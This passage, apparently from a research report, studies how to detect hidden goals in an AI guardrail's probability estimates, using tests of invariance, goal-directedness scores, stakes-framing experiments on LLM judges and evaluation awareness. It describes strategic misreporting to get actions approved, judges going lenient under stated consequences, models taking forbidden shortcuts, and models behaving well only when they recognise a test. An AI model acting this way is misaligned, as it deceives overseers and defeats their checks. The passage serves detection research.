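ln(q/(1 - q)) = ln(p/(1 - p)) + ln(α/(1 - α))

Penalizing errors in one direction more than the other therefore adds a constant to the log-odds, exactly as an outcome tilt does. The town's shift from 0.60 to 0.48 corresponds to an α of 0.38, which is within the range found for most of the economists. A tester could estimate α from real outcomes without knowing the exact posterior. If the true rate of illness is 0.60 and the network always answers 0.48, answers that were too high contribute 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 to the average error, and answers that were too low contribute 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The first contribution is 38% of the total, which matches the α of 0.38.

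A sampler that neglects graph 1 gives the same α on this question, so the tester needs questions where the two explanations predict different values. Suppose all three graphs put the probability of illness at 0.60. The sampler then returns 0.60 even if its graph weights are wrong, and α is 0.5. A constant tilt still returns 0.48, and α stays at 0.38. An estimate of α that changes with how much the graphs disagree therefore suggests sampling error, whereas a preference about illness would produce a stable one.

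This test would misclassify two kinds of network. The first has a strategic goal that affects only answers just above the guardrail's threshold. Its α would vary from question to question, so the test would classify it as merely inaccurate. The second has a constant bias left over from some quirk of training, which the test would classify as a preference. Allowing more complicated loss functions would cover more kinds of goal, but the test would also attribute more ordinary mistakes to goals. Patton and Timmermann describe a related trade-off: their tests need less knowledge of the forecaster's loss function but stronger assumptions about the data. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2023) extends the original test to many candidate pieces of information, some of them invalid, and gives a method for selecting which to use. A tester with hundreds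 of measured features per question would face the same selection problem.

### The classifier with double weight on one class

When α is 1/3, the constant is -ln 2. Giving the "no illness" class double weight in training produces the same shift, which moves the town's answer from 0.60 to 0.43. An outcome tilt, unequal costs and a reweighted class are therefore the same distortion, and none of the tests above can distinguish them.

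Fornasiere and colleagues accept this consequence. They count the double weight as a preference, and describe any such preference as breaking a prior symmetry between outcomes. This puts a simple classifier in the same category as a scheming AI, but they treat goal-directedness as only one of three ingredients of agency, along with intelligence and the range of available actions. A simple classifier has little intelligence and few available actions, so its preference makes it biased without making it much of an agent.

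Whether the weight is a preference depends on the data. Suppose that 60 out of 100 weeks had high illness, but the town's archive kept records of only half of the 40 healthy weeks. Ordinary training on the archive would put the probability of high illness at 60/80, or 0.75. Doubling the weight of the healthy weeks restores the correct 0.60. With a complete archive, the same doubling would give 60/140, or 0.43. A tester therefore can't identify a preference from the weights in the code alone and has to compare the result with the posterior.

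The label also affects what a developer does next. A class weight is easy to find and remove, but a learned feature that lowers the predicted probability of harm by the same amount may be hard to find and remove, even though the outcome regression gives the same b for both.

### Consequence invariance as a symmetry

LawZero's idea of a broken symmetry has an exact form. Imagine listing every possible world and reshuffling the list, so that each world swaps places with another. Consider only reshufflings that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event. Let s be one of these. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such s and every pair of questions that it connects:

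Q(y | x) = Q(sy | sx)

Here sy and sx are what the event y and the condition x become after the reshuffling. The past includes the training data and everything that could have caused that data.

For example, someone will draw a ball from an urn with six red balls and four blue ones. A fair coin will then decide whether a red ball means that the town poisons a well or paints a fence. The reshuffling that swaps heads and tails preserves the prior, the past and the colour of the ball, so an invariant Predictor must give red the same probability whether the coin chooses poison or paint. Answers of 0.48 for poison and 0.60 for paint would break the symmetry. The two questions are a matched pair whose correct answers are equal by definition.

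The exact posterior always passes. The probability it gives for the reshuffled question is P(sy and sx and D) divided by P(sx and D), where P is the prior and D is the data. Reshuffling leaves past events unchanged, and D belongs to the past, so D equals sD. We can therefore replace D with sD in both probabilities. The prior assigns reshuffled events the same probabilities as the originals, so the ratio equals P(y and x and D) divided by P(x and D), which is the posterior probability for the original question.

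A Predictor can pass this test without being accurate, since one that assigns 0.5 to everything is perfectly invariant. Failing doesn't show that it has a goal, because errors that serve no goal can still be lopsided, and a randomly initialised network will almost certainly fail. Bengio and colleagues therefore place the requirement on training, where the penalty must be the same for Q and its reshuffled version, and each step must be equally likely from either.

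They argue that this requirement rules out rewarding a Predictor for bringing about preferred futures. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but the one whose answers bring about a favoured event gets a lower penalty. If that event were swapped with an equally probable one, the other Predictor would get the lower penalty instead. The requirement forbids penalties from changing under such a reshuffling.

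### A forecast that steers a random walk

The most instructive example in the 2026 paper is a walk along the number line. At each step, a Predictor announces the probability that the position z will move one place right rather than left. If the announced probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the walk moves right with that probability. Otherwise, it uses the nearer of those two limits. Every announcement within the range is accurate, so the Predictor could steer the walk without making an inaccurate prediction.

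Now take the mirror image. It swaps right and left, flips the random bits that determine the steps, and turns every announced probability q into 1 - q. If the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely, the mirror image preserves it. Invariance then requires:

Q(right | z) = Q(left | -z) = 1 - Q(right | -z)

The bias is b(z) = Q(right | z) - 1/2. The equation then becomes b(-z) = -b(z), so b is an odd function and must be zero at z = 0. The table gives the bias at five positions for three ways of steering as hard as the limits allow.

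| Target | z = -4 | z = -1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 4 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | -0.25 | No |
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | -0.25 | -0.25 | Yes |
| Whichever of -3 and 3 is nearer | +0.25 | -0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | -0.25 | Yes |

Invariance rules out a Predictor that steers to 3 from everywhere, which would get there from zero in six steps on average. It allows a Predictor that holds the walk at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It also allows one that pulls towards 3 on the right and equally hard towards -3 on the left. An invariant Predictor can't favour one of two mirrored outcomes, but it can still have a goal that treats them alike, such as keeping things as they are.

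More randomness gives more protection. In one variant, the positions form a ring and a random offset moves the starting point after deployment, so that every position is equally likely. Because reshuffling the offset can turn any position into any other, an invariant Predictor must treat them all the same and can't steer towards any of them, including zero. Without mirror symmetry, it could still push the walk steadily clockwise.

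The result for the number line also depends on the prior over announcements. If the prior already assigned probability 1 to the system announcing whatever steers the walk to 3, those announcements would match the posterior and count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues accept that the definition is only as neutral as the prior.

Bengio and colleagues describe invariance as "a specification" that the honest target satisfies, "rather than a practical black-box test". To catch a violation, a tester would have to find a reshuffling that moves the relevant outcomes, and most won't be as simple as swapping heads and tails. Illness and health in the town aren't equally probable, so swapping them changes the prior. A suitable reshuffling would have to rearrange the underlying random details while keeping the rest of the world consistent. The tester must also be able to express the reshuffled events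 as questions. The urn example meets these requirements, but its answer is so easy to work out that a network might get it right whatever its goals. Developers may have more success checking the training procedure, which Bengio and colleagues think can be made invariant by construction.

### Scoring how well a goal explains the errors

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much a proposed goal improves the prediction of a system's choices over random guessing, and it can be calculated from behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024) base it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

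Their first example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The proposed utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and -1 for missing it. This function alone doesn't say how reliably the mouse will succeed, so the method considers every level of competence. At each level, it uses the most random behaviour with that average utility:

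probability of choice d = exp(β × U(d)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all choices)

Here β is the level of competence. The best match is β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 for going towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or -0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or -0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

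If nobody knows the goal, the method searches a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The score is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect. So if nobody acts on the answers of the classifier with double weight, it has no goal concerning illness by this measure, although it has a preference by LawZero's definition.

Applying MEG directly to a Predictor would count honest predictions as evidence of a goal. A guardrail that honestly reports high probabilities of harm blocks dangerous actions far more often than random guessing would, so it would appear to have the goal of protecting the town. To score only the errors, a tester could replace the random-guessing baseline with the exact posterior P. The prediction for a given goal is then P with an outcome tilt of strength k, and the score is the largest average improvement over P from any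 single value of k.

For the town's answer of 0.48, the improvement is 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.60) + 0.52 × ln(0.52/0.40), or 0.029 nats. One answer means little, because some k will fit it perfectly. If a second question about illness also has an exact answer of 0.60 and the network returns 0.48 again, the average improvement stays at 0.029. If the network returns 0.71 instead, no single k fits both errors, and the average improvement drops almost to zero.

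For strategic reports, the relevant choice is whether the answer falls below the guardrail's threshold. Suppose honest approximation would put 10% of a set of borderline answers on the wrong side, and the network puts 40% there. Assuming the network has a goal of getting actions approved then improves the prediction of which side its answers fall on by 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9), or 0.31 nats per question. The accuracy of this figure depends on the 10% estimate, which has to come from a separate study of honest errors.

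MacDermott and colleagues tested the original measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success became weaker evidence of deliberate steering. Likewise, if ordinary errors would often lead a guardrail to approve an action, its approval is weak evidence of a goal.

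The tester also needs to limit the set of possible goals, because if every question can have its own preference, some utility function will fit any list of errors. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic system looks fully goal-directed towards its own outputs, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative. The tester should search over a few outcomes chosen in advance, such as illness and approval.

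Critics doubt that any such score can be objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that measuring behaviour and inspecting a system's internals both depend on assumptions about what counts as a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and that the observer sees everything relevant. It recommends judging behaviour against the agent's own beliefs as well as the truth. For a Predictor, that would mean comparing its direct answer with its own average over graphs, but a goal can distort that average too.

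A low score is weak evidence that the errors favour no particular outcome, because it covers only the outcomes the tester thought to include. If the network favoured one supplier's chemicals and the tester scored only illness, the supplier's approvals could rise while the score stayed near zero.

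## Testing whether errors depend on wording or on the answer's stated use

A goal might depend on parts of the prompt other than the outcome. For example, the town's network could return 0.60 when a researcher asks about illness, but 0.48 when the prompt mentions that a guardrail will act on the answer. A tester can look for this by keeping the evidence and outcome fixed and changing only the wording, or only the answer's stated use.

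### Neutral and loaded wording

Neutral rewording, such as the three wordings in Potash's test, should not change the answers. If the answers differ, the rewording noise measures how unstable they are. Instability with no consistent direction is weak evidence that the AI is distorting its answers to serve a goal.

Loaded wording suggests an answer or mentions what is at stake. A prompt might add "Most engineers think the chemical is safe" or "The waterworks will close unless the town approves the chemical". If the answers follow such hints, the errors have a direction, and the tester can check whether that direction would serve a particular goal.

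However, an honest network should sometimes respond to loaded wording. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the Predictor with paraphrases, translations and pairs of prompts that present the same claim either as a fact or as something that somebody said. The correct answers to such a pair can differ. Suppose the prompt adds that the chemical doesn't cause illness, which would rule out graph 1:

| How the prompt presents the claim | Correct weight on graph 1 | Correct answer |
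|---|---|---|
| It leaves the claim out | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| As an established fact | 0 | 0.40 |
| As the opinion of an expert who is right 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| As a sentence chosen by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.60 |

An answer of 0.48 is exactly right when the hint comes from the expert but wrong when it comes from the coin toss. A prompt used to measure bias therefore has to state how reliable the hint is, or that it carries no information.

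### Experiments on language models as judges

Most experiments on loaded wording use language models to compare two answers to a question or judge whether a piece of work is acceptable. This is similar to a guardrail's function.

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah attached false labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% of the time after the swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 58% to 42%. For short stories, Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the other to a language model, and 61% after the swap. The models' brief explanations never mentioned the labels.

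Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since a factual answer from 1950 could be out of date. The date labels had less effect on the stories, where age matters less. Each condition had only 100 pairs, so the smaller differences of three to seven points come from a few pairs.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated the effect of a hint from chance. They tested seven ordinary language models and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and so work more like the Predictor. Each model judged 13,251 altered prompts and received every original prompt twice. The measure of bias was:

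excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration - share that change when the same prompt is sent again

If a fake citation changes 12% of a model's verdicts and simple repetition changes 9%, subtracting the second from the first leaves an excess of three points. Lukassen and colleagues counted a bias only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess was above five points. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of 11 tests before the subtraction but in only three after it, because the decision models rarely changed their verdicts by chance.

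Some well-known biases have nearly disappeared from the ordinary language models. Swapping the order of the two answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in the two 2024 models, but at most six in the five 2026 models. But emotional tone still affected the 2026 models, as did invented citations attached to the better answer, and all five penalised a good answer that contained padding.

All eight decision models were biased by order and tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so part of the drop could be justified.

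For four kinds of alteration, including order and claims about what most people believe, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. This happened about as often as the verdict changed. A tester who records only whether a guardrail approves an action would miss these shifts.

Two other results suggest that a model can follow hints without having a hidden goal. First, the decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, and the prompts' effects on the two groups had a correlation of 0.95. A hidden goal in one network wouldn't explain errors shared by models from many companies, although similar training could give them similar goals. Second, a claim that most people preferred the worse answer produced an excess of six points in Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 points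 in two decision models built on it. Turning the model into a decision model increased its response to the hint, though the experiment can't show which part of the process did so.

Letting a judge gather its own evidence doesn't remove the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to inspect the work of AI agents, for example by querying a database or running code. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found that it had either failed or succeeded. The note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts it had previously got right. For the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of these reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the correct conclusion.

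Brown and colleagues ran each judge three times with the note and three times without it, and compared the majority verdicts. Using majorities reduces chance changes but doesn't eliminate them. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a single run, the majority of three runs is right 89.6% of the time, so about one in ten correct majority verdicts would be wrong on a repeat even if no note were added. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the content of the note matters. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless sentence of the same length, while a confident claim had a much larger effect.

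The judges followed false notes whether the notes said the work had succeeded or failed. A judge with a goal of approving work should mainly follow notes that claim success, but on four of the five datasets the notes alleging failure did more damage. Deference to an apparent expert explains this better. That deference is also hard to remove without losing useful corrections. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an instruction to distrust earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but the notes then corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

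### Telling a judge what its verdict will decide

In *Context Over Content* (2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues tested whether judges change their verdicts when they are told what will happen to the model they are judging. Every judge saw the same fixed set of 1,520 responses in every condition. The questions came from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test safety, and MT-Bench, which covers general topics. Each question had an acceptable answer, a subtly harmful or misleading one, an openly harmful one and a refusal.

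The judges were three older open models: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each labelled every response safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments:

- **Baseline:** the prompt mentioned no consequences.
- **Retraining:** models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining.
- **Decommissioning:** models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently removed from service.
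- **Deployment:** models with consistently high safety scores would go to millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues predicted that the judges would be more lenient in the retraining condition, most lenient in the decommissioning condition, and stricter in the deployment condition. The table gives the results for the subtly harmful responses to the safety questions, where the shifts were generally largest. Its last three columns show the change from the baseline in percentage points.

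| Judge and question set | Labelled unsafe at baseline | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, HarmBench | 33.1% | -7.1 | -2.3 | -9.8 |
| Qwen2.5, HarmBench | 38.7% | -6.0 | -5.3 | -4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | -6.0 | -5.3 | -7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, WildGuard | 34.9% | -1.5 | -6.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5, WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | -2.7 | -3.3 | -4.0 |

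The largest drop on the safety questions was in the deployment condition, where DeepSeek-R1's detection of unsafe content fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Gupta and colleagues had expected detection to rise in this condition. A judge that worked out the consequences and aimed to protect users should have become stricter.

A judge that wanted the other model to do well would be lenient in all three conditions, which fits the HarmBench results better. But it should have been most lenient when the model faced decommissioning, the worst outcome for that model, and decommissioning had the smallest average effect on these responses, at 4.3 points, compared with 6.4 for retraining and 7.0 for deployment. A simpler explanation is that the judge reacts to hearing that its verdict matters, whatever the consequence. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training models to please people may have taught them to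 avoid conflict when the stakes seem high.

The added text itself, rather than the stakes it described, might have caused the reaction. All three added passages began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and no condition added an unimportant passage of similar length. Lukassen and colleagues included such a control and found that a note calling one assistant a software engineer changed about as many verdicts as notes assigning it to a group that faces discrimination.

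Each judge saw each response only once per condition, so there is also no estimate of how many verdicts changed by chance. DeepSeek-R1 ran with random sampling, so some of its verdicts would have changed anyway. If repeating the baseline changed 20% of 150 verdicts, with either direction equally likely, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. A fall of 9.8 points would be unusual for a single comparison, but this was the largest of many.

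Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote out for its 4,560 judgments in the three stakes conditions, looking for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none and concluded that the bias was invisible in the reasoning. Finding none is suspicious, and the search may have missed some of the text. The search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should sometimes appear in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The detailed results also contain only about ten DeepSeek-R1 verdicts for some groups of 80 MT-Bench responses, although the paper reports a usable verdict for every judgment.

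### The count of lenient results

Gupta and colleagues' main statistical test compares three stakes conditions with the baseline. It does this for three judges, four kinds of response and two question sets, HarmBench and WildGuard, which gives 72 comparisons. They report a shift of zero or below in 58 of the 72, and calculate that 72 fair coin tosses would produce at least 58 heads less than once in a thousand attempts. However, the paper's detailed results show 56 such shifts, of which 46 are negative and 10 are zero. The other 16 shifts are positive.

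Counting zeros as lenient makes the test too easy to pass. Six of the ten zeros come from Qwen2.5's verdicts on refusals, which it labelled safe every time in every condition, so it had no room to be more lenient.

Without the zeros, 46 of 62 shifts are negative, still far more than half. But the comparisons aren't independent, because each baseline is used in three of them. If DeepSeek-V3 happened to label a few extra responses unsafe in the baseline, all three of its shifts for those responses would tend to be negative. Averaging the three conditions leaves 24 shifts, of which 17 are negative, five are positive and two are zero. If positive and negative shifts were equally likely, at least 17 of the 22 nonzero shifts would be negative about 0.8% of the time. Even that percentage overstates the evidence somewhat, because the three judges labelled the same responses.

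Nearly all the evidence for leniency comes from HarmBench, where 30 shifts were negative (more lenient) and three were positive. On WildGuard, 16 were negative and 13 positive. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that favourable to leniency would occur about 36% of the time. On MT-Bench, which the count leaves out, the judges became harsher towards refusals. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of them unsafe in the baseline and 66% in the decommissioning condition. The sentences about stakes probably affected some verdicts, but a tester couldn't use these results to predict the direction of the effect on a new kind of question.

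### When an answer changes what it predicts

Sometimes an answer should depend on how it will be used. If the town publishes a forecast of illness, residents may boil their water, and fewer people will fall ill. An honest forecast has to account for this.

Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an intervention, just like adding the chemical. If Q(y | x, do(answer = q)) is the Predictor's probability for y when the system releases the number q, a consistent answer, one that the Predictor still gives after its release, satisfies:

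q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Suppose that the probability of illness is 0.60 without publication, and that publishing a forecast of q lowers it by 0.5 × q. An accurate published forecast must equal the probability after publication, so q = 0.60 - 0.5q, which gives q = 0.40. An honest system should therefore give 0.60 in private and 0.40 in public. A tester who expected the same number both times would mistake the difference for bias.

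Bengio and colleagues also require that releasing an answer changes only the Predictor's beliefs about the future. Publication can't affect whether illness was high last March, or which causal graph is correct. If the network's weight on graph 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when the prompt mentions publication, the change is an error, however residents would respond to the published answer.

A guardrail's decision shouldn't change the answer to its own question either. That question already sets the chemical to "added", so the correct answer is 0.60 whether or not the guardrail would approve it. The decision matters only for a different question, such as whether illness will be high next week.

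If the town doesn't add the chemical, the probability of illness is 0.2 under graph 1 and 0.4 under the other two, for an average of 0.30. Suppose the guardrail uses the general forecast for next week. If the answer is below 0.5, the guardrail approves the chemical and the correct probability becomes 0.60. If the answer is 0.5 or more, the guardrail blocks the chemical and the correct probability becomes 0.30, so no answer matches the probability that results from giving it.

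In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the number that comes closest to satisfying the condition. Here, that number is just below 0.5, where the gap is about 0.10, compared with at least 0.20 at 0.5 or above. The honest procedure would therefore release about 0.499 and get the chemical approved, as a strategic network with that goal would. Asking about the action itself avoids this problem.

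There can also be several consistent answers. Suppose the waterworks believes that the chemical prevents illness and adds it whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more. A forecast of 0.30 would be correct because the waterworks would leave the chemical out, and a forecast of 0.60 would also be correct because the waterworks would add it, so the choice of forecast determines what happens to the town.

The scaffold is supposed to make this choice using its auditable rules, but its search for consistent answers could determine the result first. If the search starts with the Predictor's initial guess, it asks what would happen if that number were released, then repeats the question with each new answer. A guess of 0.60 stays at 0.60. A guess of 0.48 keeps the chemical out, so the next answer is 0.30, where the search stops. A small distortion in the initial guess would therefore decide the result,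 and the final forecast would not show that this had happened. Trying every number from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 would take 99 questions and reveal both consistent answers.

### A two-by-two test of stated use

A tester can combine two changes to the prompt to separate a reaction to stakes from a strategic report. The prompt either states that a guardrail will use the answer or leaves this out. Separately, the answer either can or can't affect what happens. For the town, the four prompts are:

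1. **Open, use not stated:** the town is considering whether to add the chemical.
2. **Open, use stated:** the town is considering it, and a guardrail will approve the chemical if the answer is below 0.5.
3. **Closed, use not stated:** the town has already added the chemical after a coin toss, and nobody has yet counted the illnesses.
4. **Closed, use stated:** the chemical is already in the water, and the guardrail will compare the answer with 0.5 only for its records.

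In all four, the AI estimates the probability of high illness given that an outside action adds the chemical. Only the guardrail receives the estimate, so the correct answer is always 0.60. The table shows what different causes of error would produce.

| Cause | Open, not stated | Open, stated | Closed, not stated | Closed, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sampler neglects graph 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
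| Constant tilt against illness | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| General reaction to a stated use | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Strategic report when told of the guardrail | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Strategic report that assumes a guardrail | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The most useful quantity is how much more the stated use changes the answer when the decision is open. In log-odds, this is:

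(open, stated - open, not stated) - (closed, stated - closed, not stated)

The comparison gives -0.49 if the report is strategic and depends on the prompt mentioning the guardrail, and zero if it is a general reaction. Gupta and colleagues' experiment doesn't allow this comparison because it has no condition where the model is told about a consequence and also told that its verdict can't affect it.

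A network might treat any question about harm as one whose answer a guardrail will use, even if the prompt doesn't say so. The quantity above would then be zero, but the answers would be lower in the open versions than in the closed ones. An honest network that handles future events worse than past ones could produce the same difference, so the tester should repeat all four prompts with a harmless outcome, such as one involving herons.

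The design can't distinguish a neglected graph from a constant tilt, because neither depends on the answer's stated use. The matched pairs of harmful and harmless outcomes can tell the two apart.

The tester can also reverse the guardrail's rule. One prompt could say that the town will add the chemical if the answer is below 0.5, and another that the town will add it if the answer is 0.5 or more. A goal of getting the chemical approved would give the network a reason to lower 0.60 only under the first rule, whereas a general reaction to stakes would lower it under both. Each version should also have a control with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and the tester should repeat some prompts unchanged to measure chance variation.

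The number of questions needed depends on how often the goal changes the answer. If each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the quantity that combines four answers has a standard deviation of 0.6. With six sets of four prompts, an average effect of -0.49 would be about two standard errors from zero. If the goal had that effect in only one set out of ten, the tester would need about 600 sets for the average to be that many standard errors from zero.

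### Models that recognise tests

These experiments assume that a network answers test questions as it would answer real ones, but current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases in one assessment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

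A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Someone reading the model's explanations would therefore miss most cases in which it recognized a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) stresses the difference between recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice. cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether this influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

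Small experiments have found effects in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test of a single task, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

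OpenAI found the opposite pattern when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use. The models did so 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Success seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was measuring. It was 61.3% when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

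A tester therefore can't correct for models recognising the test by assuming that every model behaves better when tested. The two-by-two design is especially vulnerable to recognition, because a prompt that explains exactly how a guardrail works may look artificial. A strategic network that recognised the test could return 0.60 in all four versions and then 0.48 in real use.

Unlike these agents, the Predictor would have no memory between questions, which would make it easier to test. It couldn't use its earlier answer to the heron version to keep a later answer consistent, and a long series of similar questions couldn't make it more likely to treat the next one as a test. A tester could also ask in a separate session how likely a prompt is to come from a test, then check whether the errors vary with that probability, without influencing the answer to the next question.

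A network with no memory of earlier prompts can still detect a test from a single prompt. An invented word such as "dorvex" or an unusually tidy table might be enough, and the network's weights could contain a rule to answer accurately whenever such clues appear. The surrounding software could also supply memory by including earlier questions, dates or other records in each new prompt.

But because the Predictor's answer depends only on the current question and its context, an exact copy of a real query must produce the same answer in a test. Developers can therefore save the guardrail's real queries and replay them to check the real answers against exact or carefully estimated ones. The two-by-two test still requires changing the query, and those changes may reveal that it is a test. Replay also can't cover queries that haven't happened yet, such as one about a chemical nobody has invented.

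## Changing the compute, the training run and the incentives

The tests described so far change only the questions. Developers can also give the system more computing power, retrain it, change the consequences of its answers, or plant a distortion to see whether testers find it.

### Adding compute

If the town's answer of 0.48 came from averaging over sampled graphs, the obvious check is to draw more graphs. The table shows the expected average and its standard error for a fair sampler and for one that weights graph 1 at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

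| Graphs drawn | Fair sampler | Sampler that neglects graph 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 ± 0.063 | 0.48 ± 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.60 ± 0.020 | 0.48 ± 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 ± 0.006 | 0.48 ± 0.005 |

With ten draws, a fair sampler could return 0.48 by chance, but with 1,000 draws, 0.48 would be about 19 standard errors from 0.60. The bias from missing a rare, dangerous graph also shrinks, from about 1.5 in log-odds with 25 draws in the earlier example to about 0.04 with 1,000.

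Extra draws can rule out sampling noise, but they can't separate a goal from an innocent fault, because a goal that lowered graph 1's weight to 0.2 would produce the same right-hand column. A distortion would still be hard to disguise as sampling noise. The scaffold sets the number of graphs drawn and averages them. If each draw takes place in a fresh session, the network has no information about whether there will be ten draws or 1,000, so it can't make a distortion shrink at the expected rate.

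### Three parts of a trained network's error

More draws don't correct the network itself, and they don't affect the direct answer, which involves no draws. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, studied errors of this kind. A prior-data fitted network learns from artificial datasets, as Dhir and colleagues' network does. Hülskamp and colleagues worked with ordinary tables of data, not interventions. They measure a network's error by its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact prediction, and split it into three parts:

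- **Optimization error:** training ends with a network that is worse than the best one for its training data.
- **Estimation error:** the best network for a limited set of training data isn't the best one for the whole prior.
- **Approximation error:** even the best network of that size and design can't match the exact prediction everywhere.

The parts are averages over all questions, but the town's question can illustrate them. The numbers below are invented, and the exact answer is again 0.60.

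| Network | Answer | Extra penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best network of this design | 0.57 | 0.002 |
| Best network for the actual training data | 0.53 | 0.010 |
| Network that training produced | 0.48 | 0.029 |

The approximation error is 0.002, the estimation error is 0.008 (0.010 - 0.002) and the optimization error is 0.019 (0.029 - 0.010). On a real problem nobody knows the values in the first two rows, so developers have to learn about these errors indirectly, by training more than one network.

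### Training several networks

Hülskamp and colleagues trained groups of four small networks on increasing amounts of data. The networks in a group differed only in random seed and training data. To gauge the estimation error, the researchers compared the group's average penalty with the penalty of a network trained on far more data. Averaging tends to cancel random differences between runs.

The estimation error fell 30- to 50-fold as the data grew, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training datasets. Disagreement between the networks fell much less. Beyond about 10,000 training datasets, the rate at which two networks preferred different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Enlarging the network from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered the disagreement rate from 7.5% to 5.9%. Hülskamp and colleagues read this as a sign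 of optimization error, meaning that separate runs settle on different solutions even with more data. They think approximation error may also contribute.

They also show how much of the error averaging can remove:

average penalty of the networks = penalty of their averaged answer + gain from averaging

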